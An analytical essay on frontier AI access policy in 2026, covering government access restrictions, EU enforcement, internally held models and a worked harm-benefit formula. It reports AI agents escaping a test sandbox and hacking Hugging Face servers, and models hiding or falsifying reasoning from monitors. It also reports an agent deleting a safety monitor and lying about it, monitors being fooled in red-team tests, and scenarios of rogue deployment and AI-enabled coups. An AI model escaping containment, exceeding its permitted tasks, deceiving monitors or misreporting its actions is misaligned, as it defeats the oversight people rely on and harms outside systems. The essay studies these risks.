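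In the third intervention, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol, which it announced on 26 June, to about 20 customers at the government's request. Officials approved the customers one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI had concluded that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It accepted the arrangement as a temporary step towards wider release but objected to making such a process "the long-term default", arguing that this would deny users, developers and businesses the best tools.

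On the same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. The difference makes some sense, because officials could check a short list of Mythos customers but not the whole public. But ordinary users lost Fable 5 even for work unrelated to security.

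Commerce withdrew its directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated the model, and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. It also notes that the list of approved customers went beyond the voluntary review in the president's order.

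The direct harm to the public was small because people could use older models for those few weeks. Uncertainty about future access may do more harm. A hospital abroad that saw an American model disappear overnight has a good reason to keep a downloaded one in reserve, even if it is weaker and harder for anyone to monitor.

### European powers and voluntary promises

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

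The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Officials can check that number more easily than they can measure danger, but it is a crude guide, because a small model trained for hacking could be more dangerous than a large one trained for translation. Officials can also order a recall, but this achieves little once people have downloaded the model's weights.

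The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Companies' own thresholds would still be more credible because an auditor could discover that a company had ignored them, but the accord gives the public no say in setting them.

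California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk, and Zhang finds that governments have mostly enforced this kind of transparency without prescribing particular safeguards. Chinese rules long focused on public online services inside the country. In September 2026, however, a national standards committee warned for the first time, in a new version of its AI safety framework, that the most powerful models might get around their protections and resist being shut down. Actualno attributes DeepSeek's policy directly to this change in attitude.

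### What each decider knows and wants

Developers know the most about their models. They can test a model without its filters, retrain it to look for hidden abilities, and study how customers use the previous version. They also have the most to gain from releasing a model, especially when a competitor has just launched one. Withholding a model can also benefit a developer if it brings publicity or lets the developer use the model while its rivals cannot.

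OpenAI and DeepSeek both decide internally what the public may use. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders decide. According to 刘, DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams that include safety, law and product development, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release. This makes it harder for a product team to distort the results, though everyone involved still works for the same company.

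A government may know things that a developer does not, such as which networks a foreign intelligence service is trying to enter, but it knows much less about what users would lose without access. Its interests are also mixed. Officials take the blame for attacks but seldom for discoveries that restrictions prevented, which inclines them towards caution. An agency that tests a model early also learns what weaknesses the model can find in other countries' systems, which the NSA could exploit.

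Politics can also influence these decisions. When Commerce acted against Anthropic, the company was already suing the administration, which had called it a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. The timing does not show that the directive was retaliation, and the restriction on OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials had a wider concern. But without published criteria, people outside the government could not tell which motive was behind it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

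The European Commission doesn't sell models, but it might be tempted to favour European developers, and it depends on the companies it regulates for much of its information. Its advantage is that the law sets out when it may act and gives developers the right to be heard and to challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. A firm that builds its products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission if it thinks the developer has broken the rules.

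Appeals were much weaker in the American cases. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the Commerce letter, with a serious argument that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had told companies since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such access. But Commerce lifted the restriction after 18 days. Few courts decide such a case that quickly, so a government can largely avoid court rulings on its restrictions by keeping them short.

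Anthropic proposed a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Full transparency would be a mistake, because attackers could learn from a published test which weaknesses officials worry about, and developers could train a model to pass it. A law could still require officials to state what kind of ability triggers a restriction, decide by a deadline, and show the classified evidence to an independent reviewer with security clearance.

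Such a law would mainly protect developers and their customers from unjustified restrictions. People who fear a release have even less recourse. A water company that thinks its systems are not ready for a new model cannot ask a developer's committee to reconsider, and it will probably learn of the decision on the day the model goes on sale.

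## Is the public safer when the strongest models stay inside the companies?

If a developer keeps a model for its own staff, criminals can't get it, and a water company may never learn that it exists. Internal deployment can still be risky because the developer runs the model, sometimes with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

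### Models held back in 2026

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing a system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company had no plans to release it, but staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

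Model 2 seems to have been only somewhat better than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that it scored 1.5 points higher on a general index of ability, which he equates to about a month of progress. The gap was wider on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. But the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, so differences of a few points on this test may mean little. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

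Mowshowitz suggests that a company might keep Model 2 in-house because it is specialised for research, too dangerous to sell, or likely to help rivals catch up. The public loses little if the model is a specialised research tool. But if it is dangerous and hundreds of staff use it every day, the public has good reason to ask how the company guards it.

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October but held it back because of its behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

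Jain also said that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which suggests that OpenAI may accept more risk from a model it uses internally. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the behaviour, train against it, and build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. The cancellation kept a faulty product from customers, but OpenAI still had the base model.

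### What employees told Axios

Mills's report of 24 November describes a wider dispute among staff at both companies over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, while others believed they could fix the problems.

Mills's sources said that the strongest models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Developers have often checked a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, a company's usual checks could find nothing wrong with a model that was deceiving the company.

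The article includes no test records, so readers can't tell how often this happened, in which models or under what conditions. It also doesn't establish how many employees disagree. More than two dozen sources is a large number for a leak, but the companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees are more likely to contact a reporter than satisfied ones. Mills's sources also describe the unreleased models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. That goes well beyond what Anthropic disclosed about Model 2 in August, though the sources may have been describing newer systems.

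An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't by itself make it safe, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models despite the expense. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company confirmed or denied the claims about hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the article also contains no response from executives to their employees' fear that they would put profit before safety.

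Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to the internal-only proposal. If a model deceives the people who monitor it, taking it off the market protects customers, but the developer's staff still have to work with a model that deceives its monitors.

### The dangers that remain

Keeping a model in-house prevents most misuse by outsiders. A fraudster can't use it to write scam messages, and a foreign hacking group can't subscribe to it. This benefit is large for any ability that could cause a catastrophe the first time it was misused.

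Someone could still steal a model kept inside a company, and the theft could be especially harmful if the model were secret, because defenders wouldn't know what to prepare for. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it at least warned software maintainers that such a model existed.

Insiders, including contractors, executives and research staff, could also misuse the model, and a company may check them less closely than its customers. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Most of those chats were presumably ordinary work, but Anthropic had left these insiders without a protection that it considered necessary for the public.

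The other remaining danger is loss of control, where the model does damage that nobody asked for.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, the models escaped their isolated test environment, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and to OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

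The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets, such as login credentials, stored in OpenAI's systems and got into an application run by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

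No user had asked for this. The agents were trying to do well on the test, and some kept going for days after they had found the answer because they wrongly believed they needed more. Others recognised that the attack was unauthorised and refused to take part, but this did not stop the rest.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until four days later.

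OpenAI's safeguards were weaker in these tests than in its products, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

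This doesn't mean OpenAI should have released the research model, because a misbehavior rate a hundred times lower can still produce as many incidents if people use the model a hundred times as much. An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 laboratory runs would cause about ten incidents in 10,000 runs. If the same agent misbehaved once in 100,000 customer jobs, it would also cause about ten incidents in a million jobs, plus any harm customers did on purpose.

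Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, reported that models had escaped test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Mowshowitz reports that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that three of those cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review it began after OpenAI's incident.

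OpenAI has since deactivated the research model, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use an Astra-class model, and it monitors all of the model's activity, including its written reasoning. These rules address a real gap, but OpenAI enforces them itself.

### Can secrecy make a company less careful?

A company has to train and test a model before releasing it, so selling the model would not have removed the risk that led to the Hugging Face incident. If this internal work carries the same risk whether or not the company sells the model, the public is safer when the model stays in-house. The company could avoid that risk only by not building the model, or by building it under much tighter controls.

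Keeping a model inside the company may also make its internal use riskier. Suppose internal use carries 3 units of risk and public release would add 2. Withholding the model reduces the total from 5 to 3, but if secrecy makes the company less careful and doubles the internal risk to 6, the public would have been safer with the release. These numbers are invented and nobody has measured the effect, but there is reason to expect one. A company that plans to sell a model has to prepare it for customers, journalists and hostile testers, while staff using an internal model may tolerate faults to work faster.

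Secrecy could also reduce some risks. A company that isn't racing towards a launch might spend longer on testing, and fewer people would have login details to leak. The effect on safety depends on how the company behaves without outside scrutiny, which outsiders can't easily find out.

### A gap that grows out of sight

The strongest models are especially useful to the companies that build them, because AI can help develop better AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

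The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how fast research is moving, because Claude might lead many easy projects while progress depends on a few hard ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, which roughly agrees, although it covers the total change in pace and not just the effect of AI.

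When research speeds up, the same delay leaves the public further behind. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and a company releases each model three months after finishing it, the public is behind by the equivalent of 5.7 months of progress at the old pace. If the company stops releasing models, the gap grows each year by the equivalent of 1.9 years at that pace. Rivals could narrow the gap by releasing their own models, but less so if they also withheld their best ones.

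A company might also pull ahead while others are being careful. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, Anthropic kept using Model 2. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if it did not also pause internally. The prediction is speculative, but judging companies by what they sell can mislead, because a company could stop launching products and look cautious while still moving fastest.

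Outsiders have little evidence to judge whether keeping the strongest models inside the companies makes the public safer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and its collaborators, warns that outside researchers can see and understand less about internal models than about any others. It also discusses the concern that internal use might be a loophole in rules written to reduce risks from frontier AI. Some of those rules could in theory apply to internal models, but a company could dispute that interpretation.

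The evidence can be thin even when a company shares it. In February Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, since the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests. Those employees knew the model well, but a survey of 16 people who work for its developer is weak evidence for ruling out a serious danger.

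### Power over everyone else

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme danger of exclusive access, which is that a small group could use AI to seize power. People who try to seize power usually need soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat them. A small group with sole access to very capable AI might use it to do much of that work instead. The group could also build a hidden loyalty to itself into systems that an army or government later depends on.

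The AI systems of 2026 are probably not good enough to make a company coup possible. They still need supervision for most long jobs, and a company relies on staff, chip suppliers, electricity and the protection of the law. There is also no public evidence that an AI company is planning a coup. But one group in control of the model might be enough, even if the other executives had no bad intentions. Internal safeguards are weakest against the people who can order staff to switch them off.

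A company could also gain a great deal of power legally. With a model far better than any on sale, it could compete against its own customers in software or drug development, choose which governments to help, and direct research towards whatever it found most profitable. The worry about a few companies controlling essential technology is therefore stronger when outsiders can't use it at all.

### Would releasing the models solve this?

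People who distrust secret models may want companies to release them. Release would bring the benefits of wide use and outside testing, and it would also make it harder for a company to build a long private lead.

But the public learns little about what happens inside a company from the models it releases. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, the same week its agents were preparing to break into Hugging Face. Customers could use one of the models involved but had no way of learning about the attack. By the time a model is on sale, its developer may already be using a stronger one, and staff can use versions without the customers' filters. A rule requiring companies to release what they build would therefore have to be very strict to give the public the same access as staff, and it would give dangerous models to people with bad intentions.

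Companies could instead sell narrow services that use a secret model without giving customers unrestricted use of it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes this as one option under discussion, with products for business, science and mathematics. Such services would spread some of the benefits and prevent much of the misuse. The developer would still choose which services to offer, and would still face the risks of testing and using the model internally.

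### Making companies report

A duty to report could give the public more relevant information than a product launch does. It could require a developer to tell a regulator, within days, that it has started using a substantially stronger model, what the model has access to and how staff monitor it. It could also cover serious incidents, including those the developer contained before anyone outside noticed.

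California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Anthropic goes further and publishes detailed risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). The August report covered events only up to 15 July, so it was a month out of date when it was published. That delay may be too long for a company whose models change every few months, but without the report the public might not have known about Model 2.

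Reporting works only if the company understands what it has seen. OpenAI's staff observed some of the warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July did not know how significant they were. A duty to report "serious incidents" might not have led OpenAI to report these signs, because nobody had yet classified them as serious. A rule that named specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, would leave less to the company's judgement. It would also produce many reports of minor incidents, and regulators would need enough expert staff to read them.

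### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators can check things that a company doesn't notice or would prefer not to publish. In early 2026 METR tested the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined how the companies used and monitored them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR expected shutting one down to become harder within months.

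The evaluators saw much more than a customer would, including the models' raw reasoning. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without an announcement, and it could also remove details from the published version. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and that needing good relations with the companies influenced how hard it pushed. The four companies deserve some credit for agreeing to take part, but evaluators who need a company's permission are in a weak position.

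METR also placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors its agents. In a progress report, METR (2026) says the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on models writing down their plans honestly, and Mills's sources say the newest ones sometimes don't.

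OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. But it asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune. That period excluded the warnings in May and June and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two groups could therefore investigate how the agents behaved during the attack, but not why the company had failed to stop them earlier. A legal right of access would let investigators choose the period themselves.

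Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it did not do so for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should next time, and the increase in estimated misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" is a good reason to agree.

### Protecting employees who speak

Whistleblower protection is most useful when employees know about a danger and managers ignore it. Mills's sources spoke anonymously, which protected them but left the public unable to check their claims. If they could safely give a regulator the test records, officials could find out how often models had hidden their reasoning and whether the company had acted on it. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said in response to the article that Americans deserve to hear from the employees directly. Public testimony would help, but the most sensitive records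 should go through a confidential channel because they might help attackers.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers among some employees who work on catastrophic risks. A contractor or an engineer in another department might see the problem first, so broader protection would be better. Even then, people can't report problems they don't notice. An employee may also see one alarming test without knowing that colleagues have already fixed the fault, which is another reason to have a regulator examine the records before anyone acts on the claim.

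These measures would do more than public release to reveal that a model is badly guarded, without giving criminals access to it. But the company would be the only one able to use it. A regulator that knew everything about Model 2 still could not share its benefits with a hospital or stop Anthropic from using the model to extend its lead. Doing either would require legal power over what companies do with their own models.

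## Why would the answer change as ability grows?

A company could be right to sell one model to everyone and to keep the next one from the public, even if it weighs benefits and dangers the same way both times. The second model may help ordinary users somewhat more and the most dangerous users a great deal more. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen and how much safeguards would have to improve to compensate.

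### A worked example

One way to estimate the harm that broad access adds in a year is to multiply five quantities:

expected harm = *U* × *a* × *m* × *p* × *D*

Here *U* is the number of users, *a* is the share of them who attempt serious harm in a year, and *m* is the share of those attempts that safeguards miss. The model adds *p* to an attempt's chance of success, and each success does damage *D*.

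Suppose a model has a billion users, there is one attempt a year per million users to cause serious harm with it, and its safeguards miss 1% of attempts. Of the 1,000 attempts each year, 10 get through. If the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, it causes 0.01 extra successes a year, or one a century on average. At $10 billion of damage per success, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the average user gains $10 a year from having this model instead of the one they would otherwise use, the total benefit is $10 billion a year, a hundred times the expected harm.

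The table compares this with a much stronger model, first with the same safeguards and then with better ones.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model, same safeguards | Stronger model, better safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that safeguards miss | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Added chance of success | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $10 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
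| **Expected harm per year** | **$100 million** | **$1 trillion** | **$10 billion** |
| **Extra benefit per year** | **$10 billion** | **$100 billion** | **$100 billion** |

The stronger model is ten times as useful to the public, but with the same safeguards it does ten times as much harm as good. If the safeguards miss only one misuse attempt in 10,000, broad access again does more good than harm.

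Safeguards hardly affect the decision about the weaker model, because even if they missed every attempt, the harm would be $10 billion, which equals the benefit. For the stronger model, the harm exceeds the benefit if safeguards miss more than 0.1% of attempts. A company might therefore sell several models safely with mediocre safeguards and conclude that the safeguards work, when the models were too weak for them to matter.

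Publishing the weights of the stronger model would be far worse, because users can remove its safeguards. If safeguards blocked no attempts, the formula would give $100 trillion in harm a year, roughly the value of everything the world produces in that time. That figure is unrealistically high, since the first few attacks would leave less to destroy, but the harm would still far exceed the benefit.

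Admitting half as many people at random would halve both the harm and the benefit, so the number of users doesn't change the balance between them. Vetting improves the balance only if it excludes a larger share of the danger than of the benefit. If approved users were a hundred times less likely to attempt serious harm, the harm per user would fall as much as if safeguards had become a hundred times better, but the people left out would still lose their $10 or $100 each.

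The result depends heavily on guesses. If the stronger model were worth $1,000 a year to each user instead of $100, its benefit would match the $1 trillion of harm. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so a company could not use the example to decide whether to release a real model. The example is more useful for comparing rates of growth. Between the first two cases, harm grew 10,000-fold and benefit tenfold, so harm as a share of benefit grew 1,000-fold. Making the safeguards 100 times better reduced that increase to tenfold, from 1% of the benefit to 10%. If harm, benefit and safeguards all changed by the same factors again, harm would equal benefit.

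Whether broad access remains worthwhile therefore depends on whether safeguards and defences improve as fast as the danger grows. The same model could be reasonable to sell with good safeguards but reckless to sell with poor ones, so no level of ability separates safe models from unsafe ones in every case. This is a problem for the single threshold OpenAI proposed in 2023.

### Can danger really grow so much faster than benefit?

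A modest improvement in a model could raise an attacker's chance of success a hundredfold. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An attacker whose model gets each step right half the time succeeds in about 1 of every 1,000 attempts. With a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, the attacker succeeds in about 107 of every 1,000. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, so the 1-in-1,000 figure is too low and the actual increase would be smaller.

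The damage per success could also rise, because an AI system can repeat an attack on many targets at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) considered what would have happened if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been more capable but just as badly behaved. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This figure is speculative and concerns agents acting against instructions, but it lies between the two damage figures in the table.

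Safeguards might also become less effective as models improve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that, in a November 2026 blog post, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expected current methods of checking whether a model is aligned to degrade further, and models to become more aware of when people were testing them. Safeguards could then miss a larger share of attempts unless developers invented better methods.

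Safeguards that stop 99% of all attempts to misuse a model might stop very few of the skilled ones. British government testers needed only hours to get past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. If beginners give up at the first refusal and experts do not, the 1% of attempts that get through will come disproportionately from experts, whose attacks are also the most likely to succeed. A calculation that used the average attacker's chance of success would therefore understate the harm.

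A serious objection is that benefits can multiply too. A drug project also has many steps, and a model that makes each step more reliable could turn a hopeless project into a likely cure. If a hundred times as many projects succeeded and each was worth a hundred times as much, the benefit would also grow 10,000-fold, rather than only tenfold as assumed in the table.

The best defence of that assumption is that patients don't need access to the model that helped design their drug. A cure is a reason to let some laboratory use the model, but the benefit of broad access is only what the wider public would add beyond that. That might still be large if the best ideas came from people no company would have thought to approve for access.

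### What the formula leaves out

An expected-loss calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion, which is reasonable for losses that people can recover from. People can use what they learn from a costly fraud to prevent another, but if the damage is permanent and large enough, nobody will be able to use what was learned.

The one success per hundred years in the last column of the table is worth accepting if success means $1 trillion of repairable damage. If it meant a disaster from which society could not recover, and nothing else changed, the chance of such a disaster within 50 years would be about 40%. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to restrict access, and the reason gets stronger as the damage a model could do increases. It is also a reason to wait when a company is unsure, because the company can release a model later but may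 be unable to undo the consequences of releasing it now.

Waiting also does permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay that slowed medical research would kill people, but society would survive to notice that it had been too cautious and change its policy. This is a reason to give extra weight to disasters that would remove the chance to correct mistakes, but not to ignore the harm from delay.

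The threat of lawsuits ordinarily gives companies a reason to be careful, but large damage weakens that threat too. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even when they have followed every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. The table suggests one reason: Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion at the end of November, so a single success in the second column would cost most of what the company was worth. A company can't pay for a disaster several times that size, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent one.

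The formula gives no harm when a model has no users, which is wrong once models can act against their developers' wishes. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from July to September 2026, most of them during testing. They include one that Google disclosed in September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which Gemini got into three companies during a May test of its hacking ability, in one case by guessing passwords. In October OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

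The risk of losing control of stronger models is a reason to build them more slowly, or under much tighter control, whoever will use them. It has less bearing on who should have access, because only the danger that customers add counts against release. That added danger could still be large, because a billion users would give the model far more work, in far more places, than the developer's staff would, and most users could not tell if it was deceiving them. Vetting users for their intentions would do little to reduce this part of the risk.

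Defenders' gains favor wider access. The formula counts attacks by people using the new model, but wide access might also help people resist attacks by anyone else. Suppose criminals with older tools launch 10,000 attacks a year, each successful attack does $1 million in harm, and the new model helps their targets cut the success rate from 10% to 8%. That would prevent $200 million in harm a year, twice the harm in the table's first column. Pachocki's examples of defensive uses, quoted by Willison, include protecting infrastructure, stopping rogue agents in real time and inventing new kinds of protection.

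A $200 million saving would make no difference in the second column, where the harm is $1 trillion. Defence would have to work against the worst attacks, and in time. The unrepaired flaws found through Project Glasswing suggest that people can be slow to fix what a model finds. Giving access only to vetted security teams might also provide much of this protection.

A more capable model also gives more power to whoever keeps it private. A company that privately uses a model slightly better than those on sale gains a small advantage. If the private model could do a year of research in a week, no competitor could keep up. This is a reason against letting only the developer use the model. People who take the danger seriously may conclude that the public should have access, that some outside body should control the model, or that nobody should build it.

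In a January 2026 essay, Amodei expressed concern about a world in which everyone has a "superintelligent genius in their pocket" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But his main image, as Quartz noted, was a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of such systems working together in one place, which would give whoever controlled them an enormous advantage. Rising ability makes both broad and exclusive access more dangerous, so a company can't assume that keeping a stronger model to itself is the safest response.

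### Would the change come gradually?

If the balance shifts slowly, developers can wait to restrict access until harm starts to rise, but if it shifts within one or two releases, they have to decide before they see any harm.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one index, and finds that the best score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models without this ability, the best score has risen by only 6 points a year. One new method therefore roughly doubled the pace, and a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been far too low.

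A smooth rise in general ability can also produce a sudden change in a particular danger. In the ten-step attack, suppose the model's reliability on each step rises steadily from 50% to 90%:

| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

Testing each step of the attack separately would reveal the danger much earlier than testing only the whole attack, which would show almost nothing for the first half of the improvement. Developers therefore have good reason to test parts of a dangerous task even when their model still fails at the whole, though this works only for dangers that someone has thought of and divided into steps.

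Tests also come late. METR (2026) points out that measures such as its own time horizon or Epoch's index can detect faster progress only after a model has the new ability, and incidents come even later. By then the developer has at least one copy of the model, its staff may be using it, and a competitor may be close behind. An earlier warning would have to come from something developers can measure during training.

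### Pachocki's proposal for a limit

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity as such a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity. Companies normally keep these scores secret, but Pachocki published OpenAI's back to GPT-3.5 and argued that new abilities appear as the score falls.

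The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Pachocki expects major new abilities but does not know which |

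These small differences add up over a passage. A model that scores 0.69 would give the correct next 100 tokens about 1,100 times the probability that a model scoring 0.76 would. Predicting text that well may require the model to have learned much more about what the text describes.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. They would first need a concrete achievement, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model by reading its written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit and what they must achieve before passing it. He also wants shared standards for testing such models before anyone uses them, even inside the company.

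He thinks the matter is urgent because AI may soon speed up the training of AI. Simple ideas in the field, he believes, have often gone unnoticed for years, so systems that search for them could set off an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. In the formula, the chance of success and the damage would rise faster than safeguards could improve.

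The proposal has an advantage over testing for abilities because a developer can measure prediction while still training the model. It would also detect some progress that limits on computing power miss, since a company could stay below such a limit and still build a much stronger model. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought prediction was a better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

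But nobody can tell from the score which abilities will appear. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that mathematics and hacking would improve when they did. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The next surprises could be new medicines or new weapons. The score is therefore better suited to deciding when to stop and test a model than whether the public may use it.

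Mint's *Explained* sets out four objections that Pachocki raised to his own measure, perplexity. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It misses gains made outside pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model much more capable without lowering the score. And nobody knows how low the score can go, since some text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. Close to that minimum, small improvements in the score would bring larger gains in ability, so limits set at equal intervals would become steadily more permissive.

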